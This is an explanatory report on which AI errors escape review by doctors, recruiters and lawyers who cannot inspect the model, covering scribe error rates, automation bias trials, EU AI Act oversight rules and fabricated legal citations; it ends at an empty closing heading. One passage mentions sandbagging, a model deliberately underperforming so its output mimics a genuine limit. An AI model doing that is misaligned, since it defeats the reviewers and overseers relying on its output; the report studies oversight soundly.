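# Which AI failures escape review by domain experts who cannot inspect the model

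## What an expert sees when reviewing AI output

Output-level review means checking an AI system by reading what it produced, case by case, without access to its internals. Doctors do it when they sign a clinical note that software drafted, recruiters when they work from an AI-ranked list of applicants, and lawyers when they file a brief that a language model helped write. These reviewers know their subject but lack model access, which is the ability to examine a model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves), its internal activity or its training data, or to retrain it.

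An expert's review is often the last check before an AI output takes effect, and sometimes the only one. How well it works depends on the error. A doctor will probably spot a wrong dose in a note about a patient they saw that morning. But a recruiter may not notice that a hiring tool ranks women slightly too low, because each score can look reasonable on its own.

### Three reviewers at work

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who used a scribe to produce 7,545 notes over two months in 2024. The physicians graded 356 of the drafts, usually within hours of the visit, against their own knowledge of what had happened. They found that 18% left out something they would have written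 down, and 11.5% contained invented material. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had an error that could do serious harm if nobody corrected it. One error they rated as serious was an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which had never been part of the plan.

To judge such a draft, the doctor has the text, the patient's chart, a memory of the visit and possibly a recording, which may not be kept for long. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* holds clinicians accountable for the accuracy of each note and expects them to check every one. It also allows organisations to delete the audio and transcript after sign-off, unless they need them to monitor the tool. Deletion protects privacy, but *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* (Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the audio is deleted immediately, nobody can later verify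 the transcript. The paper proposes keeping the audio for a short period under restricted access.

The review is quick. In the orthopedic office that *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* describes, doctors took 55 seconds on average to edit a drafted note, compared with 81 seconds to write one themselves. At Davis, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words, and they left 14.9% of a subset of 960 notes unedited. Many of those unedited notes may have needed no change, since physicians in the same pilot found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they graded.

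Editing figures are hard to interpret. Emergency clinicians in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* added a median of 50 words to each draft and deleted a median of zero. Either the drafts contained little that was false or the clinicians did not notice it. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with final versions for 200 notes at another Californian hospital. Most edits concerned clinical facts, with 40% involving a test, procedure or lab order and 27% a medication. In one example, the draft gave the dose of an epilepsy drug as "one pump" and the clinician changed it to 500 mg. So doctors do catch substantive errors, but a log of edits doesn't show the ones they missed.

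A recruiter usually has less to go on. *Employment*, a European Commission guidance page on the EU's AI law, gives examples of tools that compare CVs with a job description or past hiring data and return a score, a "top 5" or a label such as "low fit". The recruiter may overrule the tool, but overruling a low score requires opening the file, and employers buy these tools because they have too many files to open. The Commission notes that background-check software used as a filter may remove candidates flagged "high risk" before a caseworker reads anything about them. If 300 people apply and the recruiter reads only the top five files, nobody reviews a mistake that ranked a strong candidate 40th.

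Lawyers are better placed in one respect, because a brief rests on statutes and published decisions, and a search in a legal database will expose an invented case citation. The search is less likely to reveal a relevant decision that the tool missed. To notice that omission, the lawyer must already know the case or repeat the research that the tool was supposed to save. Opposing counsel has good reason to check the brief, and the judge eventually rules on it, but this feedback comes only after the brief is filed.

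### What would the reviewer have to see?

Reviewers who sign off on AI output can sort its failures by what they would have to see to notice each one.

If a note contradicts the conversation it records, a careful reviewer who has both can find the contradiction. For other errors, the reviewer would need to compare many cases, because each decision is defensible alone. Later outcomes can reveal errors too, as when software calls a scan clear and the patient's tumour appears a year later. Some failures would show only in the model itself. The clearest candidate is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, because the output can look exactly like a real limit of ability.

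The three reviewers differ in how much of this they can get at.

| What would show the error | Doctor | Recruiter | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source record | Memory of the visit; the recording, if anyone kept it | The application, if the recruiter opens it | The cited decisions, in a legal database |
| Many cases side by side | Own patients only | The current applicants, rarely compared by group | Own matters only |
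| Later outcomes | At follow-up, if the patient returns | For people hired, never for those rejected | When the opponent or the judge responds |
| The model itself | No | No | No |

Professional skill helps most in the top row. A good clinician is better at checking a note against a remembered conversation, and may recognize an implausible dose without any record to check it against. Skill helps less further down the table because the reviewer lacks information. For example, a recruiter with twenty years of experience still doesn't know how the rejected candidates would have performed.

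Reviewers who cannot see what they need tend to rely on a substitute. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who oversee coding agents, AI systems that plan and carry out programming work largely on their own. The developers found reading the agents' code difficult, and one of their shortcuts was to treat passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The sample is narrow, since 12 of the 17 worked at a single technology company. But these developers used the technology heavily and understood it better than people in most professions do, so it would be surprising if recruiters or doctors took fewer shortcuts.

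### Catch rate and escape

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that reading outputs alone cannot reliably catch the errors of AI agents, and that oversight falls to users who lack the means to do it. By contrast, *For the record*, a review of voice software in dentistry and medicine, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people reviewed notes made by speech recognition. These can both be true, because a misheard word often makes a sentence look odd, whereas a wrong step deep inside an agent's work may leave the final text looking normal.

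It therefore makes sense to measure review separately for each kind of error. The catch rate is the share of real errors of a given kind that a reviewer finds. An escape is an error that passes review and takes effect. Assuming that reviewers correct whatever they find,

escapes = outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

where the error rate is the average number of errors per output. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, uses an equivalent expression and sets a second one beside it: the errors that an institution observes number only outputs × error rate × catch rate. Feedback from review comes entirely from that second quantity.

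The Davis pilot shows how much the result depends on the last term. If 5.3% of all 7,545 drafts had a potentially serious error, that is about 400 drafts in two months. This estimate is rough because the physicians were volunteers and most graded fewer notes than they had agreed to. If doctors corrected 90% of those drafts, about 40 would enter patients' records uncorrected; if they corrected 60%, about 160 would. Taylor and colleagues measured errors in the drafts but not how many remained in the signed notes, so either figure is possible.

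In a made-up example, a hospital's AI scribe drafts 2,000 notes containing 200 errors. Of these, 140 are plain errors, meaning details that clash with what the doctor remembers, and doctors catch 90% of them. The other 60 are hidden errors, which nothing on the page gives the doctor reason to question, and doctors catch 5% of them.

| | Errors | Catch rate | Caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
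| Plain errors | 140 | 90% | 126 | 14 |
| Hidden errors | 60 | 5% | 3 | 57 |
| All errors | 200 | 64.5% | 129 | 71 |

Review removes 129 errors, and 57 of the 71 that remain (80%) are hidden. The average catch rate of 64.5% is not accurate for either kind of error. It would look respectable in a hospital's report, but readers would not learn from it that review catches almost none of the hidden errors, which make up most of the remaining risk.

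The hospital's own records understate the problem. Only 3 of the 129 errors that doctors caught were hidden, so a manager relying on the log would estimate that hidden errors make up about 2% of the total, when the true share is 30%. If the vendor improves the scribe and halves the number of plain errors, total errors fall noticeably, by 35%, from 200 to 130, but escapes fall only from 71 to 64. Urging the doctors to read more carefully would also have a limited effect, since even catching every plain error would prevent only 14 escapes.

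Catch rates also depend on workload. Naito argues that a reviewing body has a fixed number of hours, and when the items submitted need more time than that, reviewers must either skip items or skim them. The catch rate then falls as the volume rises, and both changes let more failures through. Naito cites patent examination, where examiners with fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, with lower average validity. Naito presents the model as an uncalibrated hypothesis and applies it to institutions such as patent offices and courts, where anyone may submit and AI makes submitting easy. A hospital that controls its own caseload may well be able to keep up.

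### The legal duty to oversee

Naito calls human review a premise that AI governance depends on, and European law supports this claim. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, classes certain systems in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and medicine as high-risk. *Article 14* (European Commission) requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to scrutinize a machine's output less than it deserves. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of that mention.

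Most of these abilities concern one person and the output at hand. The duty to monitor the system's operation could include comparing many cases, but Article 14 does not require that the overseer have access to other cases or later outcomes. The Act covers monitoring after sale in a separate chapter.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, Article 14 also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. In the hospital example, if two doctors read every note and their lapses were independent, together they would miss only 1% of the plain errors but still about 90% of the hidden ones. The number of errors escaping review would fall from 71 to about 56, nearly all of them hidden. Real readers would probably do worse, because people who look at the same page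 tend to overlook the same things.

This law treats the three reviewers' tools differently. The Commission classifies the recruiter's ranking tool as high-risk even though the recruiter can override it. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's note on the Commission's draft guidelines, warns employers that human involvement does not by itself change the classification. Software that finds precedents for a judge and suggests how they apply is also high-risk, according to the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports from the same draft guidelines that a lawyer's tool is outside that category because lawyers do not act on behalf of a judicial authority. Checking the brief therefore depends on the lawyer's professional duties and on the court.

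None of the AI Act's high-risk duties apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, delayed them. *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

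That leaves open how to test whether oversight works. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on how effective the overseers are. With a checklist, an inspector can confirm that a named person signs each output and can stop the system. Measuring what share of errors that person catches requires an experiment, with a separate result for each kind of error.

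## How the AI's answer changes the expert's own judgement

The catch rate depends on the AI as well as the doctors, though the hospital example treated it as a fixed property of the doctors. Reading the AI's answer changes how an expert judges the case. This often helps, as when the AI mentions a disease the doctor had forgotten. But a wrong answer can lead the expert away from a correct diagnosis they would have made alone.

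### How automation bias works

Suppose a 60-year-old man has chest discomfort after meals, and an AI tool suggests acid reflux. The real cause is angina, pain from narrowed heart arteries. His doctor can come to accept the AI's mistake in four steps.

1. The answer arrives first. The doctor reads "acid reflux" before weighing the symptoms.
2. It anchors the doctor's hypothesis. Instead of asking what is causing the discomfort, the doctor asks whether it could be reflux, and discomfort after meals fits.
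3. The search for contrary evidence shortens. The doctor might have asked whether the discomfort also comes on when the man climbs stairs, but the case now seems settled.
4. Fluent text stands in for evidence. The tool's explanation links each symptom to reflux in confident medical prose. It reads like support, although it adds no new fact about the patient.

Researchers have long studied how automated advice affects people's judgement. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues' conclusion that automated cues make people less likely to look for other diagnostic information. It also cites a study of heart tracings in which the software wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases.

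*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which wrong suggestions had a particularly large effect on radiologists' accuracy. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, a smaller but still large drop.

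There is less evidence for the fourth step. The same review calls it plausible that fluent language makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly. A dermatology experiment discussed below compared an AI prediction alone with the same prediction plus a written explanation. The explanation made wrong advice more harmful to lay people, but the experiment detected no such effect in doctors.

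### Could the expert have caught the error alone?

A wrong diagnosis after wrong advice doesn't prove automation bias, since the doctor might have got the case wrong anyway. Imagine 100 cases in which the AI is wrong. Doctors working alone would diagnose 70 of them correctly, but after reading the AI's answer, they diagnose only 45 correctly. If no doctor switched from a wrong diagnosis to a right one, the AI's answer caused 25 of the 55 wrong diagnoses, and the doctors would have got the other 30 cases wrong without it.

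Changing when or how the AI's answer appears can recover at most the 25. Recovering the 30 requires something the doctor lacks, such as another test or a specialist's opinion.

To count the diagnoses that the AI's answer displaced, researchers need to know what the experts would have concluded without it. They can record each expert's answer before showing the AI's, or include a group that works without AI. The mammogram figures compare readings made with right suggestions to readings made with wrong ones, so part of the gap comes from the help the right suggestions gave.

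### A trial with planted errors

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a trial in Pakistan, which they report in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases, using conventional reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half the physicians. For the other half, they planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

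Three physicians graded the answers without knowing who had received which advice. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), physicians earned points for up to three plausible diagnoses, for the findings that supported or opposed each one, for their top diagnosis and for sensible next steps. The result therefore doesn't measure how often physicians caught the planted errors, because a physician could accept one and still earn points for listing good alternatives.

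| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Difference between means | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The 14-point difference usually quoted for this trial comes from a statistical model that adjusts for other differences in the data. The unadjusted gap, between 84.9% and 73.3%, is 11.6 points. Adjustment can widen a gap if, for example, the lower-scoring group happened to contain the stronger physicians. Both figures show a clear difference in the same direction, and both exceed the 8 points that the researchers had planned to be able to detect.

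Both figures understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because they average over all six vignettes, and only three contained a planted error. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the flawed vignettes was about 23 points before adjustment, which would put accuracy on them near 62%. The true gap could differ if physicians who noticed one planted error also became warier of the correct advice.

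The trial can't show how many correct diagnoses the wrong advice prevented, because it had no group working without AI. On the flawed cases, one group had good advice and the other had bad advice, so the gap between them combines the loss of good advice with any harm from the bad advice. A US experiment that included an unaided baseline suggests that bad advice does cause harm. McKnight's Senior Living reports that a systematically biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy to 11.3 points below that baseline.

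Another objection to blaming automation bias is that wrong information from any source might have this effect. A misleading referral letter or a senior colleague's mistaken hunch can anchor a doctor too. The Pakistani trial doesn't rule this out, because every wrong suggestion in it came from ChatGPT. An experiment could test this by giving doctors the same wrong suggestion, telling half of them that it came from an AI and the other half that it came from a colleague.

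The objection is a good reason not to attribute the whole gap to a special deference to machines. It matters less to a hospital deciding whether to rely on review, because the patient is harmed whether or not the deference is specific to machines. A chatbot can also give a doctor a suggestion in every case, which few colleagues have time to do.

### Physicians who seemed to resist

The main evidence on the other side comes from dermatology. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026 under a new title, Xu, Hu and colleagues tested 153 primary care physicians and 623 lay people. Participants saw an AI prediction in one of four forms: with only a confidence level, with a heat map of the image regions that mattered most, with similar images, or with a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can read images.

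The lay people had to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from a harmless mole. With AI help, their accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The written explanation had the largest effect in both directions, adding 13.4 points when the AI was right and taking away 21.1 when it was wrong. A bare prediction added 8.6 points and took away 14.6. The written explanations helped on average only because the AI was right on 10 of every 12 images. If the AI is right a share *a* of the time, the average change in points is

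13.4 × *a* − 21.1 × (1 − *a*)

which gives a gain of about 7.7 at the study's 83.3% and falls to zero at about 61%. This assumes that people would react to each answer in the same way if the AI were less accurate.

The physicians had a harder task. They looked at a photograph, without a history or a physical examination, and named up to three possible conditions. Their first choice was correct in 11.5% of cases without AI, and 21.5 percentage points more often with it. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy barely changed, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians rely on their own training and can resist bad advice. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes the lead author, Orson Xu, as explaining that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert may use the AI's explanation to form an opinion.

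That may be right, but the numbers are weak evidence for it, because physicians who are correct 11.5% of the time on their own have very little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one still scored zero, so the experiment would record no harm even though the physician had accepted a wrong answer.

The comparison with less experienced people has a similar problem. Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students and found that a larger share of them were "deferential", meaning they were correct only on images where the AI was correct. But each participant saw only two or three images where the AI was wrong. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would misdiagnose all of those images about three times in four, and would then count as deferential. So the label partly reflects how well people diagnose skin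 disease unaided.

The physicians also passed up a lot of good advice. The AI was right in about 79% of cases, but with its help their first choice was right in only 33%. They therefore put the right diagnosis first in at most 42% of the cases the AI got right. Counting all three of their choices, the AI's help raised their accuracy from 16.1% to about 60%, so many physicians apparently added its suggestion to their list without putting it first. That is sensible when the quality of the advice is unknown, but it shows general caution towards the AI, not necessarily an ability to tell its good answers from its bad ones.

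Zewe reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. After adjusting for the physicians' backgrounds, a prediction alone raised accuracy by an estimated 25.8 points, and a prediction with a written explanation raised it by 17.7. The difference of 8.1 points was not statistically significant. The written explanations did make physicians more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong.

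### Step-by-step explanations in radiology

Explanations seem to have helped radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Every case included a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's advice as a plain diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

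Radiologists with the step-by-step version were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those with the plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues' data on how often radiologists adopted a wrong diagnosis don't fully support their conclusion that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors. In the table below, the last column is the product of the two before it, and the ranges reflect whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

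| Form of the advice | AI wrong, per 100 cases | Share of wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed | Wrong diagnoses followed, per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 25 | 25–31% | 6–8 |
| List of five | 35 | 63–80% | 22–28 |
| Step by step | 20 | 30% | 6 |

Radiologists followed a wrong step-by-step diagnosis about as often as a wrong plain one. They were more accurate with the step-by-step format partly because GPT-4 got more cases right when asked to reason in steps (16 of the 20, against 15). They also accepted correct step-by-step diagnoses slightly more often than correct plain ones. The improvement in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that explanations help experts catch more wrong answers.

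It is hard to say how much of the benefit came from the explanation itself. The step-by-step group still did better after the researchers adjusted for whether the AI was correct. But the advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. On those cases, radiologists given the list of five scored 95.8% and radiologists given step-by-step reasoning scored 94.0%. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this restriction removes the cases where the advice made the most difference.

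The result for the list of five diagnoses is more worrying, because doctors often work with such lists and considering alternatives is supposed to prevent anchoring. When the AI's first-ranked diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the list still adopted that diagnosis in most cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of diagnoses that aren't on it.

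### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how large a drop in accuracy each experiment could detect. The dermatology physicians' accuracy was already so low that it could barely fall, while physicians in the Pakistani trial scored about 85% with good advice, which left room for a large drop. The answer format also matters, because a physician who can give three answers can include the AI's suggestion and keep their own, whereas a radiologist rating a mammogram has to choose one category.

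The errors also differed in origin, since the Pakistani researchers planted clinically significant mistakes, whereas GPT-4's mistakes in the radiology study arose on their own. A planted error may be easier or harder to notice than a natural one, depending on how carefully the researchers wrote it. The radiologists, who read scans for a living, could also compare the AI's claims with a scan. A primary care physician who rarely sees a particular skin disease has less to compare an explanation with.

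The two results on explanations may not conflict, because a benefit of two or three points would fit both. In the dermatology study, the effect of adding a written explanation to a bare prediction could plausibly be between a loss of about 21 points and a gain of about 4. In the radiology study, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning over a plain diagnosis could be between 0.3 and 14.2 points.

All of these experiments used invented or archived cases, so a wrong answer harmed nobody. One trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that doctors were copying from an AI. A classifier could not reliably tell the notes of physicians whose patients had used the chatbot from those of other physicians, and the two sets of notes did not differ significantly in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. This is good evidence against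 wholesale copying. But these comparisons would not reveal a doctor who follows the chatbot in the few cases where it is wrong, because a handful of such notes would barely change the overall pattern.

Doctors can also err by ignoring an AI that is right. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Telling doctors to be more sceptical might reduce automation bias, but it would probably also make them ignore more correct answers.

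### Forming a view first

One possible remedy is to have the expert commit to a view before seeing the AI's answer. This should help if the harm comes from seeing the answer first.

The evidence for delaying the AI's suggestion is mixed. Xu and colleagues recommend it, and *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a Columbia DBMI article about the dermatology study, reports that physicians deferred noticeably more when they saw the AI's suggestion first. The increase was largest with written explanations, at 19 percentage points. But the study's preprint reports no statistically significant difference in deference between the two orders, and final accuracy was about the same in both.

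In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 US physicians see analysis from a customised version of GPT-4 either before or after writing down their own answers. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing it. The 3-point difference between the groups' final scores was not significant, and the trial was too small to detect a difference of that size reliably. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts a doctor would act on, those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, which was significant.

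This makes sense because the AI scored 87% working alone, so physicians who relied on it usually benefited. Seeing the answer first is harmful only when the answer is wrong, and that harm is hard to see in an average over mostly correct answers. A fair test of showing the answer first would report the cases with wrong answers separately.

Writing an answer first also leaves a record, which let Everett and colleagues compare each physician's answers before and after the AI's analysis. Scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12, or about 8%. Those 12 cases are direct evidence that reading an AI's analysis can make a doctor's answer worse. The physicians' confidence would have been a poor warning, since more than 95% said the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their diagnoses.

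The benefit depends on keeping the expert's view from the AI. In this trial, physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The system had instructions to analyse the case independently, but the physician's answers still influenced it. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. A doctor who sees such a list may take it as confirmation even though it partly repeats the doctor's own answers. It would be safer to write the diagnosis down elsewhere, give the AI only the facts of the case, and then compare.

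Forming a view first added about a minute and a half per case among physicians who followed the instructions, bringing the total to around 12 minutes. That is a small addition for a difficult diagnosis. A recruiter with 300 applications can't do it for every file without losing the time the ranking tool was meant to save. But the recruiter could score 20 randomly chosen applications before looking at the tool's ranking, then closely read those where the scores and the ranking disagree.

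## Invented and misdescribed sources in legal work

Courts keep finding briefs that cite cases no court ever decided, even though a database search will expose an invented case. Presenting invented content as real is called fabrication.

The problem became widely known through *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recounts how a federal judge sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The lawyers had kept defending the cases after the judge asked whether they existed.

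A brief can also misdescribe a case that does exist. Searching for the case won't reveal that, because the search will find it.

### How a language model writes a citation

American case citations follow a fixed pattern: the parties' names, then the volume, series and page where the decision is printed, then the court and year, as in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, 678 F. Supp. 3d 443 (S.D.N.Y. 2023). A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, and its training data contained many citations. After one party's name and "v.", a second name is likely, followed by a volume number, a series and a page.

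The citation for a famous case appears so often in the training data that the most likely continuation is usually the correct one. An obscure case may appear only once or twice, or never, but the model has still learned the format of a citation, so it fills in each part with something plausible. Unless the model is connected to a database, it does not look the case up.

The invented cases also have plausible names. In an appendix to *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Court of Appeals of Georgia listed the fictitious cases in a divorce lawyer's filings, which it suspected came from AI. They include *Miller v. Miller*, *Brown v. Brown* and *Ramos v. Ramos*, and real divorce cases often have the same surname on both sides. Another is a *Reynolds v. Reynolds* from 2008, and the other side in the appeal relied on a real *Reynolds v. Reynolds* from 2015.

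In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) measured how often ChatGPT invents legal citations. They gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight successive models and checked the more than 8,000 resulting citations against legal databases. Early models invented about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The newer models also put more citations in each document and cited less famous cases, which take longer to verify.

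### What a legal database fixes

Companies that sell legal research tools address fabrication with retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the lawyer's question, so the model can take its citations from real documents instead of making them up.

The model can still describe a real case wrongly. The search may return the wrong document, because most search systems rank passages by how closely their wording resembles the question, and a close match may come from another state or from before the law changed. The model may also misread the right document. A judge's opinion sets out the losing side's arguments, the lower court's decision and laws the judge is about to strike down, all in much the same prose as the ruling itself.

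In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) found errors of both sorts in tools from the two largest American legal publishers. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land but cited a case in which the state's supreme court had struck that law down. Westlaw's tool wrongly reported that a federal appeals court had found a statute unconstitutional. The defendant had argued this, and the court had rejected it. Another Lexis answer cited a valid case, but only for its account of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, the abortion decision that the Supreme Court overruled in 2022.

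Magesh and colleagues asked three tools 202 questions in the spring of 2024 and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. They counted an answer as incomplete if the tool declined to respond, did not address the question or gave no source. The last column below leaves out the incomplete answers.

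| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | about 19% | about 50% |

The range usually quoted from this study, 17% to 33%, therefore makes a tool that often fails to answer look safer than it is. Ask Practical Law AI looks nearly as safe as Lexis+ AI, but about half of its complete answers were wrong.

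The deliberately difficult questions don't explain most of the errors. Twenty-two rested on a false premise, and 70 concerned recent changes or differences between courts, but the tools did only slightly better on general research questions.

LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) raises a stronger objection, advising caution because the products tested appear to be older versions. The problem has persisted, though. In April 2026 a federal appeals court dealt with a lawyer who admitted using Westlaw's newer CoCounsel. Vaquill, a legal data company, quotes the court's warning that the risk remains even when a trusted provider sponsors the tool.

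Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested retrieval systems they assembled themselves rather than commercial products. They combined two search methods with four language models and asked the eight resulting systems 317 questions about EU data protection law and a national civil code. The best system, which used GPT-5, made at least one unsupported or false claim in 20% of its answers on data protection and 8% on the civil code. The highest rate for any system was 48%. Search quality also mattered, since GPT-5's rate on data protection rose from 20% to 36% with the other search method.

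The best system's answers on data protection made about 18 claims each, and only about 1.5% of those claims were faulty. A lawyer checking these answers would usually have to read dozens of sound claims to find a faulty one.

### Four checks, from easy to hard

A lawyer can check a citation by asking four questions. The first three take progressively more work to answer, but the fourth is quick for a lawyer who pays for the right service.

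| Question | What the lawyer needs | Errors that GPT-5 found when given search tools |
|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | A search by name and number | Over 80% |
| Is the quotation in it? | The full text | 95% of altered quotations; 53% of wrong page numbers |
| Does it support the point? | A careful reading of the decision | 83% |
| Is it still good law? | A citator, an index of how later courts treated the case | Not tested |

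To check that a cited case exists, a lawyer has to match its name to its volume and page number, since an invented name can be attached to a real reference. Liu and colleagues give the example of a citation to *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* with the volume and page number of *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A lawyer who searches only for the number will find a real case and may stop there.

Judges quote earlier judges, and models can attribute the quoted words to the wrong one. Above the Law, a legal news site, describes a lawyer whose AI tool attributed the phrase "make a mockery of the law" to the Supreme Court's *Bostock* decision, when it came from other cases that *Bostock* cited. A search of the decision would have found the phrase, so the lawyer also had to notice whose words they were.

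To check whether a cited case supports the point it is cited for, a lawyer has to read the decision and separate the ruling from the rest. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* notes that a misdescribed case can pass both a citator search and a quick skim, because it often concerns a related area of law.

A case can be real, correctly quoted and relevant but no longer good law because a higher court has overruled it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a citation is reliable only if it has authority in the relevant place, on the relevant date and before the relevant court. Commercial citators check much of this but require paid subscriptions. Hicks reports that the nonprofit Free Law Project is still building a free one.

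The percentages in the table come from an experiment with planted errors. Liu and colleagues took passages from appeal briefs filed before 2022, altered some citations and asked AI systems to find the changes. They added 300 AI-written summaries of real rulings, most of them wrong. GPT-5 caught 84% of all the errors, but about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 raised fewer false alarms, about one warning in four, but caught only 63% of the errors.

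False alarms would probably make up a larger share of the warnings in practice, because half the passages in the altered briefs contained a planted error and most passages in real briefs don't contain errors. Many of the false alarms in the test arose because the free database the systems searched is incomplete. It returned no result for 132 genuine citations, and GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of these, while an older Google model flagged two thirds. A lawyer with a commercial subscription could resolve most such cases quickly.

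Liu and colleagues tested software, not lawyers, so the percentages don't show how many of these errors a lawyer would find. People made citation mistakes before AI too, and the checking system found more than ten genuine typing errors in the original briefs.

### Corrections that stop too early

Lawyers who learn of an error sometimes fix only the part that someone noticed. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false account of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees on the subject.

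Vaquill summarises a similar case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, in which an Oregon court found that the lawyers had deleted the fake cases but left in the statements of law those cases had supposedly established. The court called this a cover-up.

In both cases the error would have been harder to catch in the corrected filing than in the original, because a false statement about the law without quotation marks or without a citation gives the reader no invented quotation or case to search for.

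### Checking only some of the citations

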